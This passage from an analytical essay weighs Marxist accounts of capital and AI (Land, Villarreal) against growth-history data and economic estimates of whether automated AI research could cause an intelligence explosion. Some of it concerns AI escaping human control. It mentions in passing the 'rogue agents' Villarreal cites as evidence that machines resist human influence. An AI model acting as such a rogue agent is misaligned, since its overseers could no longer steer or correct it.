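Land's argument starts with Marx's formula for capital, in which someone spends money to end up with more. A firm that invests in better machines makes more profit and can buy still better machines, so the process reinforces itself. Prices direct resources to whoever solves a problem most cheaply. Land concludes that the market is already a kind of intelligence, spread over many firms, and that by building AI it is making itself more intelligent. People first made machines to get goods, but in his account competition reverses this, until goods and people matter only as means to more machines. In the essay "Machinic Desire" (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself out of its enemy's resources.

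The invasion from the future is hard to take literally. Read more charitably, it is a functional explanation like Cohen's, and like his it needs a mechanism. Competition between firms could explain why each of them automates, but not why the whole process should be heading towards a mind.

A Marxist will object that Land turns a social relation into an agent. Marx did sometimes write about capital as if it were alive, and called it an "automatic subject", but he also insisted that it is a relation between people. In *Capital* he describes a Mr Peel who took £50,000 worth of supplies and equipment and a large party of workers to Western Australia. The workers could easily get land there, so they left, and Peel had nobody to make his bed or fetch water from the river. He still owned everything he had brought, but it no longer worked as capital. If capital were an agent, it would probably have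 stopped the workers from leaving.

The objection holds for capitalism so far. But if Peel had brought robots that could cook and farm, and could repair one another, it would not have mattered that his workers left. And if AI systems one day owned companies, chose their investments and kept the profits, capital would be an agent in the ordinary sense. Land mistakenly describes something that might become true of capitalism as though it had always been its nature.

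He also gives no reason to think the process will speed up. Feedback does not guarantee an explosion in his argument or in Good's. American firms have reinvested their profits since the nineteenth century, yet output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for most of that time.

Land is no longer on the left, but some of his left-wing readers want acceleration without his conclusion. In their 2013 manifesto *#Accelerate*, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued that capitalism has begun to hold technology back, as Marx predicted it would, so socialists should automate as much as they can and share the proceeds. Land thinks this can't work because nothing would drive the machines' development once capital was gone.

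### Villarreal's universal machines

Nicolas Villarreal, the Marxist critic of left-wing sceptics, expects capitalism to produce thinking machines but doesn't regard capitalism itself as one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, Villarreal (2023) grants that capital is alien to us but denies that this makes it intelligent, since an unthinking system is still stupid however complex it is.

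Villarreal starts from structural Marxism, the school of the French philosopher Louis Althusser, which explains people's beliefs by the institutions that form them. Althusser called the process interpellation. When a policeman shouts "hey, you" and someone turns round, that person has already begun to act as a suspect. Schools, churches and newspapers do this more slowly. Villarreal argues that interpellation also works on language models, since a model told that it is a scientist answers as a scientist would. He therefore counts such models as subjects in Althusser's sense, but not yet as conscious ones, because whoever writes the prompt supplies the model's inner voice. People comment privately on what others tell them before they let it change them, and Villarreal thought a model that did this continuously would be essentially conscious. Since 2024 laboratories have trained models to reason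 at length before they answer, which is at least a step in that direction.

Language is the route from there to artificial general intelligence. People have stored their knowledge and habits of thought in language, so a machine that learns to use it acquires much of both. In October 2026 Villarreal went further and suggested that learning and using linguistic signs is itself intelligence. He stood by his 2023 guess that "artificial universal machines", able to do any work a human can, would exist by 2040.

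The recent proofs and computer break-ins he cites are good evidence against the sceptics, but they don't show that 2040 is more likely than 2030. 2040 now looks late for machines that can do research, though it is more reasonable for his universal machines, which also need dextrous robot bodies. Althusser's theory bears on who will shape the machines and to what end, and has little to do with the date.

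Villarreal is also most useful on this point. Universal machines would compete directly with workers, because they don't sleep and need electricity and spare parts rather than food. If a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for £2, employers will not pay the clerk much more than that, even if it doesn't cover his rent. Owners would keep the machines obedient and no more self-aware than the job required. They could also use machines that can converse to shape the opinions of millions of people, so workers would need their own machines to argue for the other side. Under socialism, he thinks, the machines could take part in ordinary life and learn their values from the people around them. He expects this to open a new phase of class struggle, with a new economic logic. He also argues that machines would rebel even less often than slaves and serfs did, because people can shape them so directly.

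Villarreal predicts machines as capable as people, but in 2023 he called the singularity a "bourgeois dream". He argued that a superintelligence would have to think in shared symbols, which others can read and influence. He also argued that no machine would be best at everything, so there would be many AIs and no single winner. Both points count against an all-powerful alien mind, though the rogue agents he cites in 2026 suggest that influencing machines is harder than he had hoped. Neither point is relevant to how fast machines could improve, because a machine that reasons in plain English can still design a better one, and many rival machines might improve each other faster than one machine alone.

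He has a more economic reason to expect stagnation. If general-purpose labour becomes very cheap, a factory owner can buy more of it instead of investing in better equipment. This may well happen in warehouses and offices. But research is labour too, and cheaper researchers make inventions cheaper. An AI company that sells better machines would have a strong reason to buy more research labour.

### Possible, explained or wanted

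All these writers accept that something greater than present humanity is possible. Noonan goes no further, but Bogdanov, Trotsky, Bernal and Steinhoff also reconcile Marxism with wanting it. These four agree with Moravec that people should not cling to their present form, but he relied on competition and they rely on planning, so they have little to say about the successor that rival companies are now trying to build.

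Land and Villarreal reconcile the two views on the mechanism, since both expect the pursuit of profit to produce the machines. Land welcomes the result but abandons everything that made Marx a socialist, while Villarreal would welcome it only if workers took control. They also disagree about acceleration, but neither estimates the returns to research, and a theory of capital can't settle that disagreement without those estimates.

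## Whether history contains discontinuous transitions

Until someone measures the returns to fully automated research, the past is the main evidence about how technology accelerates. Believers in a singularity see technological change that has sped up for thousands of years, while Marxists see one kind of society replacing another. Both could be right, but the evidence is much better for some periods than for others.

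### Curves that end at a date

Henry Adams calculated his limit of 2025 with a rule borrowed loosely from physics. In a 1909 essay, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), he divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The religious phase lasted 90,000 years and the mechanical phase 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would last about 17 years and an "ethereal" phase about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the last phase would end in about 2025.

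The rule fails because its results depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years when counted in years, five years when counted in months (the square root of 3,600 is 60), and 173 years when counted in centuries. Adams's dates come from counting in years, and nothing about the history of thought favours that unit.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population since the birth of Jesus and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. David Roodman, who studied long-run growth for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, thinks they chose the day as a joke. When that day came, a little over eight billion people were alive, and population growth had fallen by half since its peak of 2.1 per cent a year in 1968.

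As Fisher and Severini explain, Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But under his law of accelerating returns, a new technology with a steeper curve then replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so growth across successive technologies remains exponential. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

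Kurzweil's evidence for the longer stretches of time is a chart of milestones such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other shows the gap before the next. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking towards the present. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the milestones himself. Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists compiled by other people, which gave much the same line.

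The answer doesn't help much, because people who compile such lists all know the recent past in more detail. Suppose a family has records of one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from ten years ago and one from last year. The gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart even though nothing in the family has accelerated. The writer Kevin Kelly added that a chart that measures time back from the present will always converge on the present, so one drawn in 1500 would have shown a singularity in 1500.

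Moore's law doesn't have this problem, since engineers can count the components on a chip, but MacKenzie showed how much the trend depended on companies' willingness to keep paying for it.

### One curve or several steps

Population and output are better evidence than milestones because nobody has to decide which events to include. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates going back a million years. According to Ord's summary, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population. Kremer's explanation was that more people have more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, and better ways of getting food let more people survive. If a population twice as large grows twice as fast, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as it did for the chip designers whose infinitely many doublings fitted into four years.

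Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 the Old World, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology. The others followed roughly in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. This fits his theory, but there are only five cases, and the Old World also had horses and more plants suitable for farming.

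The feedback loop between population and new ideas broke down in the twentieth century, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer and new ideas no longer led to more people. Extrapolating a feedback loop is therefore risky, though AI might restore this one if wealth could be used to create AI researchers without more births.

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced the single curve with several exponential ones. He combined estimates of world output over two million years and found that three modes of growth fit them well. The figures below come from a draft of May 2000, with doubling times converted into annual growth rates.

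| Mode in Hanson's preferred model | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% |

A change of mode doesn't need a sudden event. Suppose an old sector of the economy is a thousand times as large as a new one, but grows by 1 per cent a year while the new one grows by 10 per cent. For the first 56 years, the whole economy grows by less than 2 per cent a year. Over the next 49 years, its growth rate climbs to 9 per cent, although neither sector's own rate has changed.

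When Hanson added four steady curves together, his average error was 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best single curve that runs to infinity. But a model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better, so the smaller error isn't decisive. His industrial doubling time of about six years is also partly a projection. In his preferred model, industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020, and world output has never doubled nearly that fast.

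Roodman returned to a single curve but added random shocks, so that plagues and wars could delay growth and lucky inventions could speed it up. He fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His estimate of φ in the first section's growth equation, dX/dt = gX^φ, is about 1.55, so each doubling of output tends to take about a third less time than the one before. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

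Roodman then tested the model by using only the data up to 1700 to simulate many possible histories of the following century. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90 per cent of simulations, while growth since 1990 has been slower than in most. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the past. His conclusion is good evidence for a break because he had set out to describe history with one smooth process.

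World output has also grown more slowly than his curve projects. Without shocks, output on that curve would double between 2019 and about 2028, which requires growth of 8 per cent a year. Actual growth has been about 3 per cent.

### Ten thousand years from one paragraph

All these models depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so Roodman's earliest figure for world output is four million people multiplied by $400 each. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

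A calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took part in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, shows that the evidence for accelerating growth can depend on a single population estimate. Suppose output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which implies a world population of only about 15,000 at the start. There were surely more people than that, so growth must have accelerated. But if historians have underestimated the population in the year 0, and output only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold rise over the previous 10,000 years. That is believable without any acceleration, so the evidence for it disappears.

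Garfinkel finds almost no evidence that the modern rise in growth continued a long trend, and he thinks a one-off transition fits at least as well. Christiano replies that steady acceleration is the simpler hypothesis and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better. Roodman, replying to Garfinkel, objects that the growth rate needn't be proportional to size for growth to be explosive, since any φ above 1 is enough. But when Garfinkel fitted the population estimates up to 1700, his range for φ ran from about 0.8 to 1.5, which includes slowing, steady and explosive growth.

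So neither believers in the singularity nor sceptics can appeal to ten thousand years of measurements to show that change has accelerated or held steady.

### Farming

According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people took up farming independently in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds after the climate stabilized at the end of the last Ice Age. The earliest farmers lived in the Middle East more than 10,000 years ago, and they probably took two or three thousand years to fully domesticate wild wheat and barley.

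With the shift to farming, the growth rate of output rose more than two hundredfold on Hanson's figures, but output itself didn't jump. Even at the new rate, a village of 1,000 people gained less than one person a year. The biggest change was in the kind of society, as stored grain came to support landlords, tax collectors and armies. This change was also slow, and the most common interval between farming and the first large state in a region was about two thousand years.

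The timing of the first farming favours a materialist explanation. People about as intelligent as the first farmers had lived for tens of thousands of years without farming. Then a material condition changed, and people who had no contact with one another began farming. Yudkowsky's premise that intelligence has always been the source of technology can't explain this change, because intelligence had stayed about the same.

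He has a good reply, though. If human intelligence hardly changed during the period, the period can't show what happens when intelligence does change, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

### Industry

Older histories of Britain describe a take-off in the late eighteenth century, when spinning machines and improved steam engines appeared. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that national output grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley later reduced this estimate to just under 2 per cent. Because the population was growing quickly, the revision made a proportionally larger difference to estimated growth in output per person, which fell from about 1.6 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, a rate that takes about 140 years to double output per person.

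Much of the revision came from correcting the weight given to each industry. An industry that grows by 7 per cent a year adds 0.7 of a percentage point to national growth if it makes up a tenth of the economy, but only 0.14 if it makes up a fiftieth. Cotton grew very quickly from a small base, while most people still worked in farming, building, domestic service and crafts that had hardly changed.

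Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages obscure the Industrial Revolution. They argued that it was concentrated in regions such as Lancashire, that it changed how people worked, and that the statistics miss much of the labour of women and children. They have a point, but it is mostly about social change, so Crafts and Harley could accept much of it and still be right about output.

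The three questions about breaks therefore have different answers for Britain. The level of output did not jump. The growth rate rose and stayed higher, though the change took several generations. Income per person had grown slowly for centuries before the 1830s, and has usually grown by 1 to 2 per cent a year since. Britain also became a different kind of society. By 1851 more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns, and only about a fifth of British workers were still in farming.

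As other countries industrialised, the change became visible worldwide. According to Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling of world output that ended in 1570 took 600 years. Later doublings took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years. If this was a single accelerating trend, its acceleration has been interrupted for half a century.

Garfinkel points to a material explanation from the economic historian Robert Allen. Trade had made English wages unusually high, and English coal was unusually cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself in England but would have lost money elsewhere. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute the claim about wages, because they find that women who spun by hand earned very little. Christiano also doubts that the timing fits an explanation based on fossil fuels. Garfinkel concedes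 that coal mattered little to growth before the nineteenth century and attributes the earlier rise largely to trade and to American crops such as potatoes and maize.

Brenner's explanation starts with farm leases rather than wages, and Malm's starts with owners' control over workers. In all three accounts, people adopted new methods because of what labour, land or fuel cost them, and inventors' ingenuity alone was not enough.

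### Jumps in single technologies

Economies change slowly partly because they contain so many things. Individual technologies can change faster, and *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measured how often they do. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record has been rising by two points a year and suddenly rises by 200, the jump equals 100 years of progress.

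AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one such jump. The group treats this share as an upper bound because it had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and he supposed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

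Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for the cause of each of the ten events. The atomic bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, came from new physics. In 1987, a new class of materials conducted electricity without resistance at temperatures far higher than theorists had thought possible.

Other jumps occurred when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had improved steadily since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for crossing speed jumped in a single day after years of gradual progress in aircraft. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, had to be extremely fast to cover the distance at all. Transatlantic telegraph cables also produced sudden jumps, in 1858 and again in 1866, after the first cable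 had failed.

The other discontinuities happened more because someone had an unusual reason to pay for them. The Pyramid of Djoser exists because a pharaoh wanted it. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, which never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and its shells rose 25 miles, when the previous record was about one mile. New York's George Washington Bridge was designed using a new theory and became the busiest road crossing in the world.

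Several of these jumps changed little. For example, nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well it does its job. If smaller and less certain jumps are included, 13 of the 16 trends in product features contained one, compared with two of the six trends in performance. A sudden record on an AI test is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the economy.

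The threshold cases are more relevant to automated research. If AI improves steadily but can't run a laboratory until it masters the last few tasks, the laboratory's output might jump when AI masters them. Grace thinks anyone who compared the progress of rockets and planes could have predicted the missile's jump.

The survey includes a projected singularity that did not occur. The size of British warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was close to that curve, but no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

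### Crops, horses and class struggle

Historical records can also be used to test what caused societies to change in kind. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat, a database in which historians and archaeologists have coded the features of 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and AD 1900. They measured each society's size, its levels of hierarchy and the sophistication of its government, then tested 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, to find which best predicted these measures a century later.

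The causes that stood out were farming (both its productivity and how long a region had practised it) and military technology (above all iron weapons and cavalry). Trade, irrigation, public works, religion and the measures of internal conflict added little.

States also grew in bursts. The largest expanded in the third millennium BC, stagnated in the second, expanded again in the first after iron and cavalry spread, and then fluctuated for about 1,500 years. Very large empires appeared three or four centuries after horsemen did. The empires probably did not give rise to cavalry, because stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea had invented mounted warfare. The change was faster in Hawaii, where several chiefdoms had long divided the islands until one ruler acquired Western guns and soon conquered the rest.

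These results support a form of materialism that Marx might not have endorsed, because means of destruction matter at least as much as means of production. Technology comes before political structure, as Cohen would expect. Selection happens through competition between societies, which is close to Carling's proposal and to Vinge's argument about rivals who refuse to automate. A companion study, *Rise of the war machines*, finds that military technology advanced with world population, contact between regions, iron and horses, while the size and government of particular states played no major role. The link with population resembles Kremer's idea that more people produce more inventions.

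The results seem to count against the view that class struggle drives history, but a Marxist can reply that the study hardly measured class struggle. Its proxies for internal conflict were social stratification, the number of ranks in a hierarchy, whether people grew grain or root crops, and human sacrifice. None of these measures how much lords took from peasants or how hard the peasants resisted. The study also tried to explain the complexity of the state, not the mode of production. In Brenner's account, England and France differed in who held the land, but they could get almost identical scores in a database of this kind.

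Other objections are statistical. A weapon might predict an empire without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. The model accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation between societies, but partly because a society usually resembles itself a century earlier. Excluding this effect, the figure is between 58 and 71 per cent. Gaps in the record are also a concern. An earlier Seshat study, on belief in moralising gods, treated missing evidence as evidence that people lacked the belief. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the conclusion depended on this, and the Seshat team retracted the study in 2021. Some members of that team also worked on the 2022 paper, which fills gaps with a range of plausible values. This is better practice, but it can't recover the missing evidence.

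### Whether another break is due

Hanson calculated that if the next break resembles earlier ones, world output will start doubling every one to three weeks. His method has had one success, which is that the version with four added curves, using only data up to 1900, predicts 35-fold growth in output over the following century, and the actual growth was 37-fold. Forecasting the date of a new mode is much harder. If industry multiplies world output about as much as farming or hunting did before giving way, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If Hanson instead counts how many times each mode's own part of the economy doubles while it is the largest part, the dates become 2067 and 2075.

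Two transitions are too few to establish an interval between transitions, and they don't show that growth must stop accelerating at some finite rate. Roodman notes that if each new mode were a hundred times faster than the last, the one after next might arrive within days, so a series of steps can lead to a singularity just as a smooth curve can. In another version of his model, production uses up natural resources, and explosive growth turns into collapse.

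Breaks in growth and social organisation have happened, but rarely, and only where material conditions allowed them. Farming required a stable climate and suitable plants, while industrialisation required markets, fuel and a reason to save labour. Those conditions did not guarantee a break. Song China in the eleventh century had coal-fired ironworks, printing, paper money and large cities, but it did not industrialise. Someone comparing it with Britain in 1780 would have found many of the same conditions in both places and could not have told from growth rates alone which one was about to change.

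## Whether labour, computing power and society limit the feedback

An AI laboratory is easier to study than an eighteenth-century economy because its managers know how many researchers and chips they have, what both cost and how quickly their AI systems improve. These figures are directly relevant to the main materialist objection to an intelligence explosion.

Good's argument relies on designing machines being an intellectual activity. A materialist can accept this and add that it is also a labour process, Marx's term for people using instruments to turn one thing into another. In an AI laboratory, researchers use chips and electricity to turn an existing model, its code and its training data into a better model. A more intelligent machine improves the thinking, which is only one part of this process. If a researcher thinks for a day and then waits nine days for an experiment to finish,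 a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast still needs more than nine days. The objection, then, is that more intelligence leads to more discovery only if the other things research needs also become more plentiful, or if intelligence can replace them.

### Other people as an input

In a New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that recursive self-improvement happens to civilisations rather than to individuals. People today can do far more than people ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they learn from one another. Chiang thinks a clever machine would lack other people to learn from.

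One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. Suppose an old compiler produces slow programs, and someone writes a new one that produces fast programs. If the old compiler translates the new one, the new compiler runs slowly but produces fast programs. If it then translates its own code, the resulting compiler runs fast too. Repeating this step brings no further improvement unless someone writes a better compiler.

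This is a good argument against a single brilliant AI working alone, but a laboratory can run many copies of one. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They add that copies could share their internal states directly instead of using words, which might make large teams three to ten times as effective. Such a population looks more like Chiang's civilisation than his compiler. It might still be a poor civilisation, because a thousand copies of one model may all think of the same experiment, which a thousand people with different educations probably wouldn't do.

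In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues go further than Chiang and deny that large models are agents. They compare the models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the tens of thousands of workers who rated such models' answers. In a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

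Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine could in principle form and revise its own picture of the world, since brains do. But in March 2025 they thought such systems were very far off and that making models larger would not produce them. That view is much harder to defend after the Riemann proof, in which a model trained largely on people's writing helped to find something none of those people had written.

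Their point about where the knowledge comes from still matters, because human-made data might run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If so, a laboratory with a million artificial researchers might still have to wait for people to write, rate and correct material. The shortage should be mildest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can set exercises and check the answers, and worst where only people can judge the result.

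### Fewer fish and more anglers

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was a hundred or a thousand times greater than ours.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved, but in the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the dwindling supply of easy discoveries, so it makes no difference whether people or machines do the research.

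He is right that the pond gets harder to fish, but the research equation already includes this difficulty as β. If fish become twice as hard to catch while the number of anglers triples, the catch still rises, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether the feedback continues.

Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of the process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the process runs only ten times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, but the share that isn't automated can shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete removes about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. If people do the last tenth of the work, two doublings leave them with 1.6 per cent, and the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to about sixty.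 On METR's figures, that task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. More than half of the growth came from extra computing power, however, so task length would grow more slowly on a fixed stock of chips.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic: every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. Thorstad invited believers to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially. The length of tasks that AI can complete is now one such measure, though Ord's warning about infinite time horizons applies to it.

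Whether bottlenecks rule out a singularity also depends on how large an explosion has to be. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, uses "singularity" for a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. A tenfold acceleration that then ran into a bottleneck could meet that definition but would fall far short of Thorstad's.

### How far thinking can replace computing power

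Computing power is the scarcest instrument in AI research. Researchers need it to run experiments, and economists know how to ask whether more researchers, or cleverer ones, could manage with less of it.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing. If σ is 2, a laboratory that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will use four times as much computing per researcher. If σ is ½, it will use about 1.4 times as much. If σ is 0, it won't change the ratio, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

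Now suppose that AI multiplies the supply of research labour while the number of chips stays the same. If labour and computing start out equally important, total research effort grows as follows:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

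When σ is ½, effort can never more than double in this example, even with a billion artificial researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model treats all research computing alike and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can replace computing very well. Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0, so labour can hardly replace such experiments.

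The results differ because computing became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, relative to wages, while the largest models need a hundred times as many calculations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before. Over these years, the companies bought far more computing per employee. If research depends on the number of calculations, they were switching to an input that had become cheaper, as firms do when inputs are substitutes. If it depends on full-size experiments, they kept paying for an input that had become more expensive, presumably because their researchers could not do without it.

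The conditions for a software explosion depend on which model is right. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research has to exceed β. In the earlier example of an explosion, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, labour's weight would have to be more than two-thirds. If σ is below 1, computing power eventually limits progress, and an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

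The data can't settle the choice. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its released models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would have little effect on the results, but Whitfill and Wu admit that if the true ratio changed a lot, the estimate for full-size experiments could be badly wrong.

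Even if progress depends on the results of full-size experiments, more intelligent researchers might be able to predict those results from smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth as large were enough, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Researchers already make such predictions to some extent, and if each generation of AI systems made them better, computing power would limit progress less. Davidson and Houlden report interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would work about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. If nothing could replace computing power, they would slow down by 90 per cent. But these were guesses about having less computing power, and a laboratory with a thousand times the labour and the same computing power would have a more extreme imbalance between the two.

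### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Progress accelerates only if the returns to research exceed 1, meaning that efficiency doubles more than once for every doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, where it doubled about 1.4 times. They raise this estimate to about 4, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and because further gains come after the main training run. They then lower it to 1.2, because computing power would be fixed and the easy improvements would run out. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. These adjustments are all reasonable, but several are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1.

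*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* sets its own estimate beside others:

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and that estimate does not account for a fixed supply of chips. If σ were 1 and computing had a weight of two-thirds in research, the estimate of 1.89 would fall to 0.63.

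Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Much of this would come from the one-off jump in the research workforce. Their median guess is that automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. If that pace then held steady, a year would bring eight years of software progress, which they count as four years of AI progress because they attribute half of AI progress to software. A year could therefore bring more than three years of AI progress even if feedback caused no further acceleration. The forecast depends on computing power, since they assume a σ of exactly 1. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand or check what the machines are doing.

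*Efficiency vs Capability* models what happens while AI can do only part of the research. In this model, an explosion requires AI to become more efficient at tasks it can already do and to take on new ones, both fast enough. Efficiency alone isn't enough because the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, and nor is taking on new tasks, because the same chips have to cover more work with no more artificial researchers to do it. The returns on taking on new tasks look comfortably high, at 3.45, while the returns on efficiency are only just above the threshold, at 1.07. When the paper draws the uncertain numbers at random from their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the draws produce an explosion. The paper points out that this isn't a 49 per cent probability. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it could only make an explosion harder.

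Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold differently, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. To meet it, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive.

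Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would put the true figure below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they expect recent points to be worth more than earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithms have improved about threefold a year, but one estimate they list is tenfold. If that were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough.

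Some algorithms may also help only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithms have brought larger gains to large models than to small ones. If this is inherent in the algorithms, a software feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips would stall sooner than past progress suggests. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they were looking for ones that suited the growing number of chips their employers bought each year. With no new chips to plan for, they might look for different algorithms, as a historian of technology like MacKenzie would expect.

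### What AI did in the laboratories in 2026

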